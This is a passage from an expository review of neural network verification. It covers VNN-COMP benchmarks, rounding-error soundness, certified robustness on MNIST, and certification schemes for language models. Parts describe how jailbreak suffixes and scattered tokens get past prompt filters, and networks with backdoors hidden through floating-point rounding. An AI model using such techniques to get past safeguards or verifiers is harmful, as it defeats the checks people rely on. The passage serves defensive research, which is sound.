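Such a definition is easy to get wrong. In their formula for monotonicity, Boetius and Leue constrain only the input that increases and let the others differ between the two runs. If two bearings have equal wear but different temperatures, each counts as at least as worn as the other, so neither estimate may exceed the other. The network's estimate therefore cannot depend on temperature. The formula is exact but much stricter than the concern behind it. Giving both runs the same values for every input except wear would fix this.

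Boetius and Leue ran no experiments, but CAISAR, a platform that automates similar constructions, gives some idea of how much harder they make verification. Alberti and colleagues asked whether two networks, each with five inputs between 0 and 1, always agree to within 0.125. Every verifier they tried ran out of time. They also rewrote the ten ACAS Xu properties in physical units. The networks take rescaled numbers, so the usual files don't contain figures such as 55,947 feet. CAISAR handles physical units by adding the conversion to the network. The verifier PyRAT proved six of the ten properties in their usual form but only two with the conversion included. Another verifier, nnenum, gave the same answers both ways except where it crashed.

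Researchers could therefore work around the format, with drawbacks that depended on the verifier. In 2025, the verifiers themselves were as much an obstacle to comparing two networks as the file format was.

### How tool developers choose the problems

Each year researchers and companies propose benchmarks, which are sets of related problems, for VNN-COMP, and the teams entering tools vote on them. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. If fewer do, but at least one does, it enters an extended track that is scored separately. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportionate share.

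Under these rules, a team gains nothing by voting for a benchmark that its tool can't run, and may give its rivals up to 100 points. The competition reports don't give reasons for the votes, but the incentive favours problems that most tools already handle. Tool developers also write many of the problems. The team behind α,β-CROWN, which won again in 2026, proposed or co-proposed seven of the 25 benchmarks in 2025. But for one benchmark it left out the easy cases by removing every image that basic linear bounds could certify.

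### Problems altered to fit the tools

Kaulen and colleagues reprint the proposers' descriptions of the 2025 benchmarks, in which several proposers say they changed the system to make it verifiable.

One benchmark uses vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on the same attention mechanism as large language models. Because transformers are hard to verify, the α,β-CROWN team limited the networks to two or three layers. The team also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity computed from the input, with batch normalisation, which is linear after training because it uses fixed numbers. The resulting networks have around 70,000 parameters and classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

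Another benchmark concerns learned indexes, which predict where a database keeps a record. The original design is a tree in which one network selects which of several others makes the prediction. This selection step was inconvenient or impossible for the verification tools to handle, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree.

In the power-grid benchmark, a network predicts how to run a grid for a given demand. The proposers vary the demand around a known case in a way they concede "does not exactly match physical laws". They set the size of the variation and the permitted violation by testing whether a standard attack algorithm could easily find a counterexample. The numbers in the property therefore depend on what an algorithm can find as well as on how much overload an engineer would tolerate.

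For a drone benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof then applies to the real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

Some other changes were harmless. VNN-LIB 1.0 doesn't support sine or cosine, so the power-grid team moved the formulas that need them into the network. This makes the file odd to read but doesn't change the property.

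### What the benchmarks ask for

The table groups every benchmark by the kind of property it tests, based on the proposers' descriptions. Each pair of numbers gives the regular track first and the extended track second.

| Kind of property | Benchmarks | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer throughout a norm ball around an image | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, CORA, ViT, VGGNet16, Traffic Signs, YOLO; from 2026, Challenging Certified Training | 3 + 4 | 8 + 0 |
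| Same answer throughout another region around a known input | MetaRoom, Dist Shift, safeNLP | 3 + 0 | 3 + 0 |
| Requirement specific to the application | ACAS Xu, cGAN, NN4Sys, LinearizeNN, Collins RUL, cersyve, LSNC-ReLU, ml4acopf | 6 + 2 | 8 + 0 |
| Test of the verifiers themselves | SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, TLL Verify Bench, Relusplitter | 3 + 1 | 4 + 0 |
| No description published | MalBeWare, CCTSDB, Collins Aerospace; from 2026, four more | 1 + 2 | 1 + 6 |
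| Total | | 16 + 9 | 24 + 6 |

A few benchmarks mix different kinds of properties. For example, Collins RUL includes some robustness properties, and Relusplitter reuses old problems on networks rewritten to be harder to verify.

Robustness is less dominant here than Alberti and colleagues' judgement suggests. In the 2026 regular track, as many benchmarks had application-specific requirements as had norm balls. Robustness problems still outnumber application problems, because some benchmarks contain far more problems than others. Of the track's 3,373 problems, 2,227 (66%) concern some form of robustness and 684 (20%) concern an application. But each benchmark carries the same weight in the scoring, so a developer who wants to win has good reason to work on both.

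Some regions in the second row of the table are more like norm balls than they sound. MetaRoom deals with movements of a robot's camera, which are a realistic worry. But the movements are tiny, for instance a hundredth of a millimetre, and the proposers reduced each one to a lowest and highest value for every pixel. Like the brightness property for the stop sign, the resulting region includes many images that no camera movement would produce.

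The application-specific benchmarks are the best evidence against the streetlight reading. LSNC-ReLU, the drone benchmark, concerns Lyapunov stability. A Lyapunov function gives each state of a system a number, rather like its energy, which is lowest at the target. If the number keeps falling as the system moves, the system must settle at the target. Verifiers have to prove that the number keeps falling across whole regions of states, not just near a few recorded flights. In cersyve, a network marks states of a control system as safe. Verifiers have to prove, throughout a bounded state space, that every marked state obeys the safety constraints and that the system never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one.

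The power-grid properties cover the balance of power at each node and the limits on lines, generators and voltages. Collins Aerospace, an aviation company, contributed the benchmark on the remaining life of components, which includes monotonicity but checks it only around particular recorded inputs. People who run aircraft or power grids would recognise all of these requirements, and none is a norm-ball property restated in other terms.

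Most of these benchmarks have a small number of meaningful inputs. Five of the eight have six or fewer, whereas every benchmark in the norm-ball row has at least 784. This fits Alberti and colleagues' explanation that people fall back on robustness when they can't say what the right answer is. It fits the proof-technique explanation equally well, because a verifier can search an entire six-dimensional space much more easily than a space of images.

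The cGAN benchmark is an attempt to avoid both difficulties. One network generates a camera image of a vehicle from a stated distance and four other numbers, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The property to verify is that the two distances roughly agree. Because the inputs are five numbers instead of thousands of pixels, the property can refer to what is in the picture. But a proof shows only that the two networks roughly agree with each other, and either could be wrong about real photographs.

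### Whether a richer format brought new properties

VNN-LIB 2.0 came out in 2026, between the two competitions. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with the first version of the format. The first version had no precise grammar, so developers wrote incompatible variants. It also did not let users refer to several networks, and those who merged networks to get around this verified a file that nobody would deploy.

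In the new version, a user can declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and set conditions on hidden neurons. The user can declare one network "equal-to" another, as a proof of monotonicity requires, or "isomorphic-to" another if it has the same structure but different weights. "Isomorphic-to" is suited to comparing a network with a retrained or compressed copy. Either declaration lets the verifier reuse one network's bounds on the other, which it could not do with a merged file.

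All 25 benchmarks from 2025 returned in 2026, some of them revised, along with five new ones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four of the five new benchmarks exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0. They had not yet received descriptions of these four, but the names match the format's new features: monotonic ACAS Xu, isomorphic ACAS Xu, a multimodal network and a nonlinear cruise control problem. New properties therefore seem to have followed the new format within months, so the old format had probably been delaying some of them.

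None of the four won enough votes for the regular track. Every benchmark in the regular track also comes in a VNN-LIB 1.0 version, so none of them needs the new features. The only new benchmark in that track consists of 60 local robustness problems on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Its proposer chose them for their difficulty, after α,β-CROWN had failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 such problems within 1,000 seconds each. Developers can also adopt VNN-LIB 2.0 without supporting comparisons between networks, because they may declare that their tool accepts only one network at a time. Wide adoption of the format is therefore weak evidence of wider interest in the properties it can express.

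A single vote is limited evidence, since proposers had only from April to June to write benchmarks in a new language. Placement in the extended track can also be temporary. Seven of its nine benchmarks from 2025 moved up to the regular track in 2026, including Lyapunov stability and the power grid. Tools may also become easier to extend. The runner-up in both tracks in 2026 was vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code and entered in every benchmark. If comparisons between runs stay in the extended track for several years while tools get better at them, that would be evidence for selection by proof technique.

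### Proofs over real numbers

Most verifiers ignore the rounding in real networks, which usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers with about seven significant digits. If a computer using these numbers adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000, it gets 0 instead of 1, because it rounds 100,000,001 down to 100,000,000. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. The order of operations can vary with the hardware and the software library, and the file that stores the network doesn't specify it.

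Rounding errors are usually tiny, but an attacker can exploit them. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an algorithm by Jia and Rinard that searches for floating-point counterexamples to properties that verifiers have proved over the real numbers. They also cite networks that Zombori and colleagues built with hidden backdoors, which a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding. Such a verifier is sound, in the sense defined earlier, only for an idealised network. In principle one could instead verify the low-level code that runs the network, but existing software verifiers struggle with code that large and complex. PyRAT does account for rounding, but its developers promise this only for runs on a CPU, not a GPU. In this case, the convenience of real arithmetic has shaped how the system is modelled but not how the property is defined.

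The problem disrupted the 2025 competition. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the proposed counterexample to check whether it violates the property. They found that the same counterexample could succeed on one machine and fail on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results, one requiring an exact violation and one allowing an error of a millionth. The regular track had 62 wrong or unsupported answers under the first rule and 495 under the second. Most of these came from SobolBox, whose author says its claims of proof are unsound. But NNV, another verifier, also lost fifth place under the second rule.

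Allowing an error relaxes the conditions and so changes the problem. One tool may then correctly prove the original property while another correctly refutes the relaxed one. Under the 2026 rule, the input of a counterexample must meet its conditions exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input, using a fixed version of the software on an ordinary processor. If the output also meets its conditions exactly, the counterexample stands, and any tool that reported a proof is wrong. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the organisers accept the counterexample but don't penalise tools that reported a proof. Two tools can thus give opposite answers to the same question without either losing points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and concede that, for these borderline cases, they have no definition of a valid counterexample that doesn't depend on the software.

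In VNN-LIB 2.0, users declare which kind of number they mean. A user who declares "real" lets the verifier ignore rounding and accepts that the result may be unsound. Roy and colleagues allowed this because they did not want to exclude the many existing verifiers that work this way. A user who declares 32-bit numbers asks for a proof about the network as it will actually run, which those verifiers cannot give.

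## Where certified robustness departs from human judgement

People worry that an attacker could fool a classifier into giving a wrong answer. A norm-ball certificate only rules out a changed answer. Ruling out a changed answer and ruling out a wrong one are equivalent if small changes to an image never change what it shows. That assumption fails for handwritten digits at radii where researchers had already proved robustness.

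### Two definitions of a fooled classifier

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, set out both ideas formally. They write O for a labelling oracle, an idealised source of the correct answer for any input, which in practice means asking people. The oracle gives an image its true label, or a "garbage" label if the image shows nothing recognisable. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example for a classifier f is any input x* that an attacker has made so that

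> f(x*) ≠ O(x*)

The usual definition describes a failure of local robustness. The attacker starts from an image x that f classifies correctly and looks for an x* within ε of it such that

> f(x*) ≠ f(x)

This condition no longer includes the oracle's label for x*. Instead, researchers assume that changes of size ε or less never alter the true label, so O(x*) = O(x).

Tramèr and colleagues say the switch was made for convenience, because the broad definition depends on the oracle and "has proven difficult to work with." Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, explains that testing a classifier on arbitrary images requires paying people to label each one, which is slow and expensive. With a norm ball, a researcher can give every image in the ball the original image's label and score the classifier automatically. Goodfellow had co-written the 2015 paper that introduced this shortcut,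 and he called the result a "toy game" for basic research. He wanted the ball's radius, ε, to be as large as possible without changing the true class, so that the test would cover more of the input space. He also thought it a misconception that the changes should be imperceptible, although Mangal and colleagues give imperceptibility as the original motive.

According to Goodfellow, the norm ball was meant to make scoring easy, and the game drew so much attention because defenders found it extremely hard to win despite its simplicity. Choosing a test because it is easy to score is still a streetlight effect, but in this case the convenience came from automatic evaluation rather than a proof technique.

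### Changing the digit but not the answer

Tramèr and colleagues looked for failures that the usual definition leaves out. They call an image an invariance adversarial example if it lies within ε of the original and f still gives it the original label, but people now see something else. They worked on MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved robustness at large radii.

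Their attack does not use the classifier. For each test digit, it rotates training images of other digits by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, and shears and resizes them to find a close match. It then changes the brightness of each pixel in the test image by at most ε to bring it closer to the match. At ε = 0.4, a black pixel (0) can become as light as 0.4, and a white pixel (1) can become as dark as 0.6. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the same limit.

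Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label that differed from the original. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

| How the images were made | ℓ∞ limit | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
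| Automatically | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at that radius, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 60% or 63% of the images (the paper gives both figures). On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

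### How a correct proof led to wrong answers

The proof was correct, but certified accuracy counts the answer on an altered image as correct if it matches the original image's label. When an alteration turns a 3 into a 5, a network must still answer 3 to pass. A perfect classifier therefore could not be certified at radius 0.4 on any digit that someone can turn into a different digit within that radius.

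Mangal and colleagues prove a theorem that states the missing assumption. If the true label is constant throughout the ball around every natural image, certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker who stays inside the ball. The proof replaces the true label of the altered image with that of the original, which is valid only under this assumption. They call the assumption mild and consider it feasible because images with different labels are at least 2ε apart in standard datasets.

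In MNIST, the gap between dataset images with different labels doesn't guarantee that every image near a digit keeps that digit's label. Leaving out the 1s, Goodfellow found that the closest digits with different labels were 0.76 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so balls of radius 0.3 around them don't overlap. Yet people relabelled 21% of the automatically generated images at that radius. The gap is measured only between images in the dataset, and a nearby image outside the dataset can still look like a different digit.

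*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), which reports an earlier version of the experiment, includes a simple case. Suppose a classifier first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. If the original image is pure black and white, this step erases changes of up to 0.4 to any pixel, so the classifier's answer provably can't change. A person looking at the altered image sees the grey strokes and may read a different digit.

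Tramèr and colleagues argue that a network like this can do well on ordinary test images because datasets contain features that predict the label there and survive large changes, but have little to do with what people mean by the label. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8. In their mathematical model of the problem, the true label is the sign of a number x₁, which is either ½ or −½. A second number, x₂, is either 1 or −1, and in the tidied-up training data it nearly always has the same sign as x₁. A classifier that reads only x₂ scores almost perfectly on that data, even if an attacker can change each number by 0.99. But changing x₁ by just over ½ can reverse its sign, and therefore the true label, so the same attacker can make the classifier wrong every time.

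Oversized radii are only part of the problem. Networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained to resist larger changes agreed with people less often on the relabelled images, and even training at radii below 0.1 made a network agree less often than one with no defence. On the successful automated images at 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, while five networks built for robustness, some of them for other norms or smaller radii, agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

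The evidence from photographs is weaker. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19, but the ImageNet smoothing certificates described earlier reach a radius of at most 3, so they don't cover such a swap. On CIFAR-10, however, the usual tests may already allow changes that alter what people see. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that stayed correct on 74% of images under a standard ℓ∞ attack, and predicted that accuracy would level off at around 90% with further scaling. From a small study, they estimated that human accuracy would level off there too, because the attack had produced some images that no longer fitted their labels. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports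 a similar impression at the common radius of 8/255, though only informally and in defence of a disputed method.

### Why nobody can write down the right distance

One alternative to ℓ∞ is a distance that reflects what people see. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every image x, every image with the same true label is closer to x than any image with a different label. They state in Lemma 4 that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

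Having an aligned distance is equivalent to having a perfect classifier, because each can be built from the other. Given an aligned distance for road signs, one can store a labelled photograph of each kind of sign and give any new photograph the label of the nearest stored one. The label is always right because a stop sign, for example, is always closer to the stored stop sign than to the stored yield sign. Given a perfect classifier, one can define an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and to 1 otherwise.

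This somewhat weakens the streetlight criticism, because it is hard to blame researchers for not using a property they could state only after solving the whole problem.

Lemma 4 can't justify the choice of ℓ∞ or a radius of 0.4, though. An aligned distance must put every stop sign closer to every other stop sign than to any other kind of sign. A verifier needs only some region around a photograph in which the right answer stays the same, and that region may leave out most stop signs. Tilts of up to ten degrees form one such region, and a small enough norm ball forms another. The lemma gives no reason to prefer one of these regions to another.

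Mangal and colleagues also hold that nobody can formally specify, in general, when two images have similar meanings. One could train a second network to detect this similarity, but an attacker might then fool both it and the classifier at the same time.

### Attackers who don't stay in the ball

Even a perfect measure of visible change might not describe what attackers do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty recent papers used roughly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it by at most ε in some norm. They looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would have to make undetectable changes, and did not find a compelling example.

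In one scenario, somebody illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match while an automated system scans for copies. The pirate has to keep the match watchable, but can crop the picture, add a large border or film a television screen. Viewers want the pirate to evade detection and will tolerate visible changes, even though these changes are very large in any pixel norm.

An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every classifier. Wind also knocks signs down, so designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway.

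Gilmer and colleagues then tried this looser kind of attack on the best MNIST defence of the time, a network trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 0.3. They allowed any change to the background that left the digit intact, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused misclassification, after a median of six tries.

They admitted that "content-preserving" is hard to formalise and that no obvious function decides whether a change qualifies. As a practical substitute, they proposed listing kinds of changes that preserve content, training on some and testing on the rest. This measures robustness instead of proving it. They suggested that researchers who wanted to keep the norm ball could present their work as machine learning and drop the claims about security.

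Norm-ball research continued much as before. In February 2026, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* still described adversarial robustness as the most studied property in neural network verification. The selection hypothesis predicts this persistence, but we would also expect it if researchers had a good argument for keeping the norm ball.

### The case for keeping norm balls

Mangal and colleagues try to provide that argument. They concede that practitioners have not widely adopted certified defences and that real attackers face different limits, but they defend the norm ball on several grounds.

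Some researchers call norm-ball robustness a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. If noise that nobody can see changes a network's answer, something is wrong with the network, even if no attacker would bother to exploit it. This argument is convincing at small radii, but it fails once the ball includes images with a different true label, because a perfect classifier would then violate the requirement. Meeting the requirement also guarantees little. As Jacobsen and colleagues point out, a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust.

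Mangal and colleagues argue from rotations that norm-ball robustness is the basis for other kinds. The argument holds mathematically, but it is less clear whether the robustness itself carries over. They cite two studies in which better norm-ball robustness came with better robustness to other changes. But Goodfellow, who had hoped for this in 2015, had concluded by 2018 that defences did not generalise beyond the ball. He noted that all existing certificates were specific to one norm, and asked for certification methods based on something other than local smoothness. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that leave the network's label the same, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes helps there, though the MNIST results suggest that it can hurt.

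More recent work gives the idea some indirect support. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes that norm-bounded attacks succeed because networks accept far too wide a range of images as examples of a concept, including many that look like noise to people. As this predicts, more robust networks accepted a narrower range. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared how people and networks classify images that one network treats as equivalent. Results for all the robust networks closely tracked human performance, but results for only some of the standard networks did. However, a network trained for ℓ2 robustness grouped images in ways that people and other networks didn't fully share. Neither finding depends on a certificate, so both support training networks to be robust more than they support proving that networks are robust.

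The strongest reply is that certificates end a cycle of attack and defence. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that later attacks had shown to be weaker than reported. Later attacks can't do this to a correct certificate, because it covers every attack inside the ball, including those nobody has invented yet. Mangal and colleagues extend this argument to networks in use, where a network could answer only when it can certify the image it has just received. If an attacker moved that image by at most ε, the original lies within the certified ball around it, so the network would have given the original the same label.

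Certification settles the contest only under its own assumptions. Tramèr and colleagues beat a certified network without leaving the ball, by changing what people saw in the image, and the attacks by the pirate and the man with the bag fall outside the ball. An attacker can also push an image to where certification fails, so that the network gives no answer, which could leave a car without a classification as it approaches a junction. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) supports research on certification but warns that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness may create security risks, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes.

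*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, offers a more modest defence. It concedes that neither ℓ2 nor ℓ∞ models human perception perfectly, but defends both because they make the threat mathematically explicit. They do, and Tramèr and colleagues needed an explicit definition to show exactly where it went wrong.

### Properties that cover more

The method for rotations works for any change that a few numbers can describe. For changes that nobody can reduce to a formula, such as a different style of handwriting, researchers can train a generative network to produce the altered images and put the ball around the network's inputs. The Dist Shift benchmark in VNN-COMP takes this approach. The proof then covers only images that the generator can make, and somebody still has to judge whether those images are realistic and keep their labels.

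*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) starts from a different objection, that certified balls miss the images a network will meet in use. The largest MNIST radius in VNN-COMP 2021 was 0.05, and no two MNIST images of the same digit are that close in the ℓ∞ norm. Verified balls around the training images therefore covered none of the test images. This is a reason not to rely on certificates issued in advance. It matters less if researchers certify each test image directly, as they do when measuring certified accuracy, or if each input is certified as it arrives.

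Geng and colleagues instead define the region by what happens inside the network. For any input, each ReLU is either on (its output is positive) or off. For the digit 1, they listed the neurons that were on in at least 99% of the training images and those that were off in at least 99%. They call such a list a neural activation pattern. A verifier then proved that every possible input that produces this pattern gets the label 1. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) produced the pattern, and no test image of another digit did.

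At a threshold of 100%, fewer neurons qualify than at 90%, so the pattern is looser. It matched 1,124 of the 1s but also eight images of other digits, and Geng and colleagues could construct inputs that matched the patterns of two digits at once. At 90%, only 126 of the 1s matched the pattern.

Geng and colleagues suggest that their pattern could serve as a candidate machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. That claims too much, because the pattern comes from the network under test. The proof shows that the network is consistent over a large, irregular region, but it doesn't rule out an image in that region that people read as a 7. Ruling that out would require the oracle again. A larger region also leaves more room for such images.

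A later paper, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), removes neurons that the proof doesn't need from the pattern, which enlarges the region it covers. In one ACAS Xu scenario, a head-on encounter where the advice is a weak left turn, balls around three reference points covered 4.23% of the relevant inputs, while a trimmed pattern learned from the whole region covered 32.43%. The researchers could also estimate patterns for VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, but they couldn't verify them because current verifiers can't handle a network of that size. They had defined a property before anyone had a technique that could prove it at the scale they wanted.

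## What has been proved about language models

Researchers working on image classifiers had a short list of labels and a way to measure how far an attacker had changed a picture, but they have neither for language models. A prompt is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and two tokens can't differ by 0.1 the way two shades of grey can. Deleting "not" from a sentence changes a single token and reverses the meaning.

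One could limit the number of changed tokens instead. But Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that someone who wants a harmful answer has no reason to hide the text they add to a request, and that the added text may be longer than the request itself.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, trace the difference between attacks on image classifiers and attacks on language models to the kind of failure involved. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack, because the label should change, so researchers needed a limit that kept the picture roughly the same. Instructions for making a bomb are unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so limiting changes to the prompt would serve no purpose.

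The output is harder to deal with, because "harmful" has no mathematical definition. Early researchers searched responses for particular phrases. Most now ask another language model to judge, which Rando and colleagues call circular. Many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and a defence that screens outputs with a similar model can score almost perfectly while missing the same cases as the judge. Using human judges is difficult too, since a non-expert can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Anyone who wants a proof therefore has to replace "harmful" with something else.

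### Boxes around sentences

One option is to turn sentences into points and go back to verifying regions. The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP does this to address the concerns that a chatbot will not admit to being a machine when a user asks, and that a medical chatbot will give dangerous advice. For the first concern, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (*NLP Verification*, 2024) want a classifier that recognises the question however the user words it.

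Researchers generate variants of each question in a dataset by misspelling words, changing words or rephrasing the question. A network called Sentence-BERT converts each variant into a point, and a verifier tries to prove that a classifier gives the right label everywhere in the smallest box containing these points. Kaulen and colleagues list 1,080 of these problems for 2025. In the benchmark, each point has 30 coordinates and the classifier has one hidden layer of 128 neurons.

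Boxes suit bound propagation, but they contain much more than the variants. If two variants have embeddings (0.2, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.4), the box also includes (0.2, 0.4), which may not correspond to any sentence. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. They found that small norm balls around single sentences were easy to verify but covered few other sentences, while larger balls covered more and were harder to verify. Boxes built from variants did better than norm balls on both coverage and ease of verification.

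A box can also contain a sentence that doesn't belong there. The language model Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the point representing the new sentence falls inside a verified box, the proof guarantees the wrong label. Nobody can find such errors by inspecting the box, because there is no general way to turn a point back into a sentence.

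The proof covers only the small classifier, not Sentence-BERT or the chatbot, which could still lie after the classifier had recognised the question. The benchmark paper suggests using verified classifiers as filters for larger systems, but the specification is incomplete even for that purpose. All 1,080 problems require the same label, so a classifier that gave every sentence that label would pass them all.

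### Checking shortened prompts

Kumar and colleagues start from a filter that labels prompts as safe or harmful. Their concern is that an attacker could get a harmful request past it by adding text. Their defence, erase-and-check, deletes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens, and runs the filter on every version. If the filter flags any of them, the system treats the whole prompt as harmful. This gives the following property for a request P and added text α:

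> If the filter flags P, erase-and-check flags P + α, for every α of at most d tokens.

The proof takes one line. One of the shortened versions is P itself, and the filter flags P. The proof doesn't depend on how the filter works, so the filter can be a neural network of any size.

If the added tokens may be anywhere in the prompt, the system has to try deleting every possible combination. For a prompt of 100 tokens and up to three deletions, that means

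> 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751 checks

where the terms count the ways to delete zero, one, two and three tokens. The cost depends heavily on what the attacker may do:

| Where the attacker may add text | Most tokens added | Checks for a 100-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 1,811 |
| Anywhere, scattered | 3 | 166,751 |
| Anywhere, scattered | 6 | about 1.27 billion |

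More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged each version of a safe prompt with an independent probability of one in a thousand, the system would reject about 2% of safe prompts with 21 checks and practically all of them with 166,751. Real errors are not independent, and Kumar and colleagues trained one of their filters on shortened safe prompts to avoid false alarms. Using that filter, the system still accepted 99.2% of safe prompts when checking versions with up to six scattered deletions, but it took an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

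The certified accuracy is the filter's accuracy on harmful prompts that nobody has altered. On a test set of 120 prompts, this was 92% when the filter was the language model Llama 2 and 100% for the specially trained filter. Raising d doesn't lower these figures, but it increases running time and false alarms. The guarantee counts a prompt as harmful only if the filter flags it, so it doesn't cover the 8% of harmful prompts that Llama 2 missed.

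It doesn't cover rewording either. Deleting tokens can undo an addition but not a paraphrase, so the proof technique limits the property here. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself for future work. They had a reason beyond convenience to choose this property, since other researchers had already shown that text added at the end of a prompt could defeat safeguards. But they knew of no attack that scattered tokens through a prompt, and included that case to show how versatile their method was. The selection hypothesis fits that part of the work well.

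Other researchers have adapted randomized smoothing. Gaussian noise isn't well defined for tokens, so *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) removes random parts of the user's message and keeps the operator's instructions fixed. An earlier defence, SmoothLLM, changes random characters in copies of the prompt and combines the responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because attacks lose their effect gradually. It assumes only that they fail with probability at least 1 − ε. This is more realistic, but the new bounds rely on measurements of known attacks, whereas a certificate is meant to cover unknown ones too.

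### Comparing answers with a small guide model

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, replace "harmful" with "off topic". A health service, for example, would not want people using its chatbot for help with tax fraud. Let L(y | x) be the probability that a model answers prompt x with the text y, and let F be the set of forbidden answers. The model has a domain certificate at level ε if

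> L(y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every y in F

There is no norm ball here, and the prompt can be any text of any length.

Emde and colleagues know of no useful bound of this kind for an ordinary language model, so they build a system around one. They train a much smaller guide model on permitted subjects only. It assigns a probability G(y) to each answer without receiving the prompt. When the main model proposes an answer y of N tokens, the system releases it only if

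> L(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ × G(y)

The deployer chooses the test's threshold, k. If an answer fails the test, the main model tries again. After T failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

To see why this gives a bound, consider one attempt. The main model proposes y with probability L(y | x). If that is more than 2ᵏᴺ × G(y), the system never releases y. Otherwise, the chance of releasing it is at most 2ᵏᴺ × G(y). Over T attempts, the chance that the system answers y is therefore at most

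> T × 2ᵏᴺ × G(y)

The prompt does not appear in this expression, so an attacker can't raise the bound by finding a cleverer prompt. Suppose the guide gives each token of a ten-token answer about tax fraud a probability of 0.01. With k = 2 and T = 1, the bound is 4¹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. If the guide instead gives each token of a ten-token medical answer a probability of 0.05, the bound is about ten million times looser.

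But each bound applies to one exact sequence of words, and there are many ways to explain tax fraud. If there were 10¹⁴ of them, each with a bound of 10⁻¹⁴, the total probability could be as high as 1, and the certificate would rule out nothing. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that F is too large to add up or even to describe precisely, and instead certify the worst case over a finite dataset of off-topic answers. As an illustration, they suggest ε ≈ 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. Such a service handles about 315 million requests a year, so it would produce any single forbidden text at most about 0.3 times a year on average. For a list of a thousand texts, the same bound would allow up to about 300 forbidden answers a year.

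The certificate also makes the system less useful. The main model alone scored 73.4% on a set of medical questions. With a certificate at 10⁻⁵, the system scored 66.7%, and at 10⁻¹⁰ it scored 47.7%, because it rejected more correct answers.

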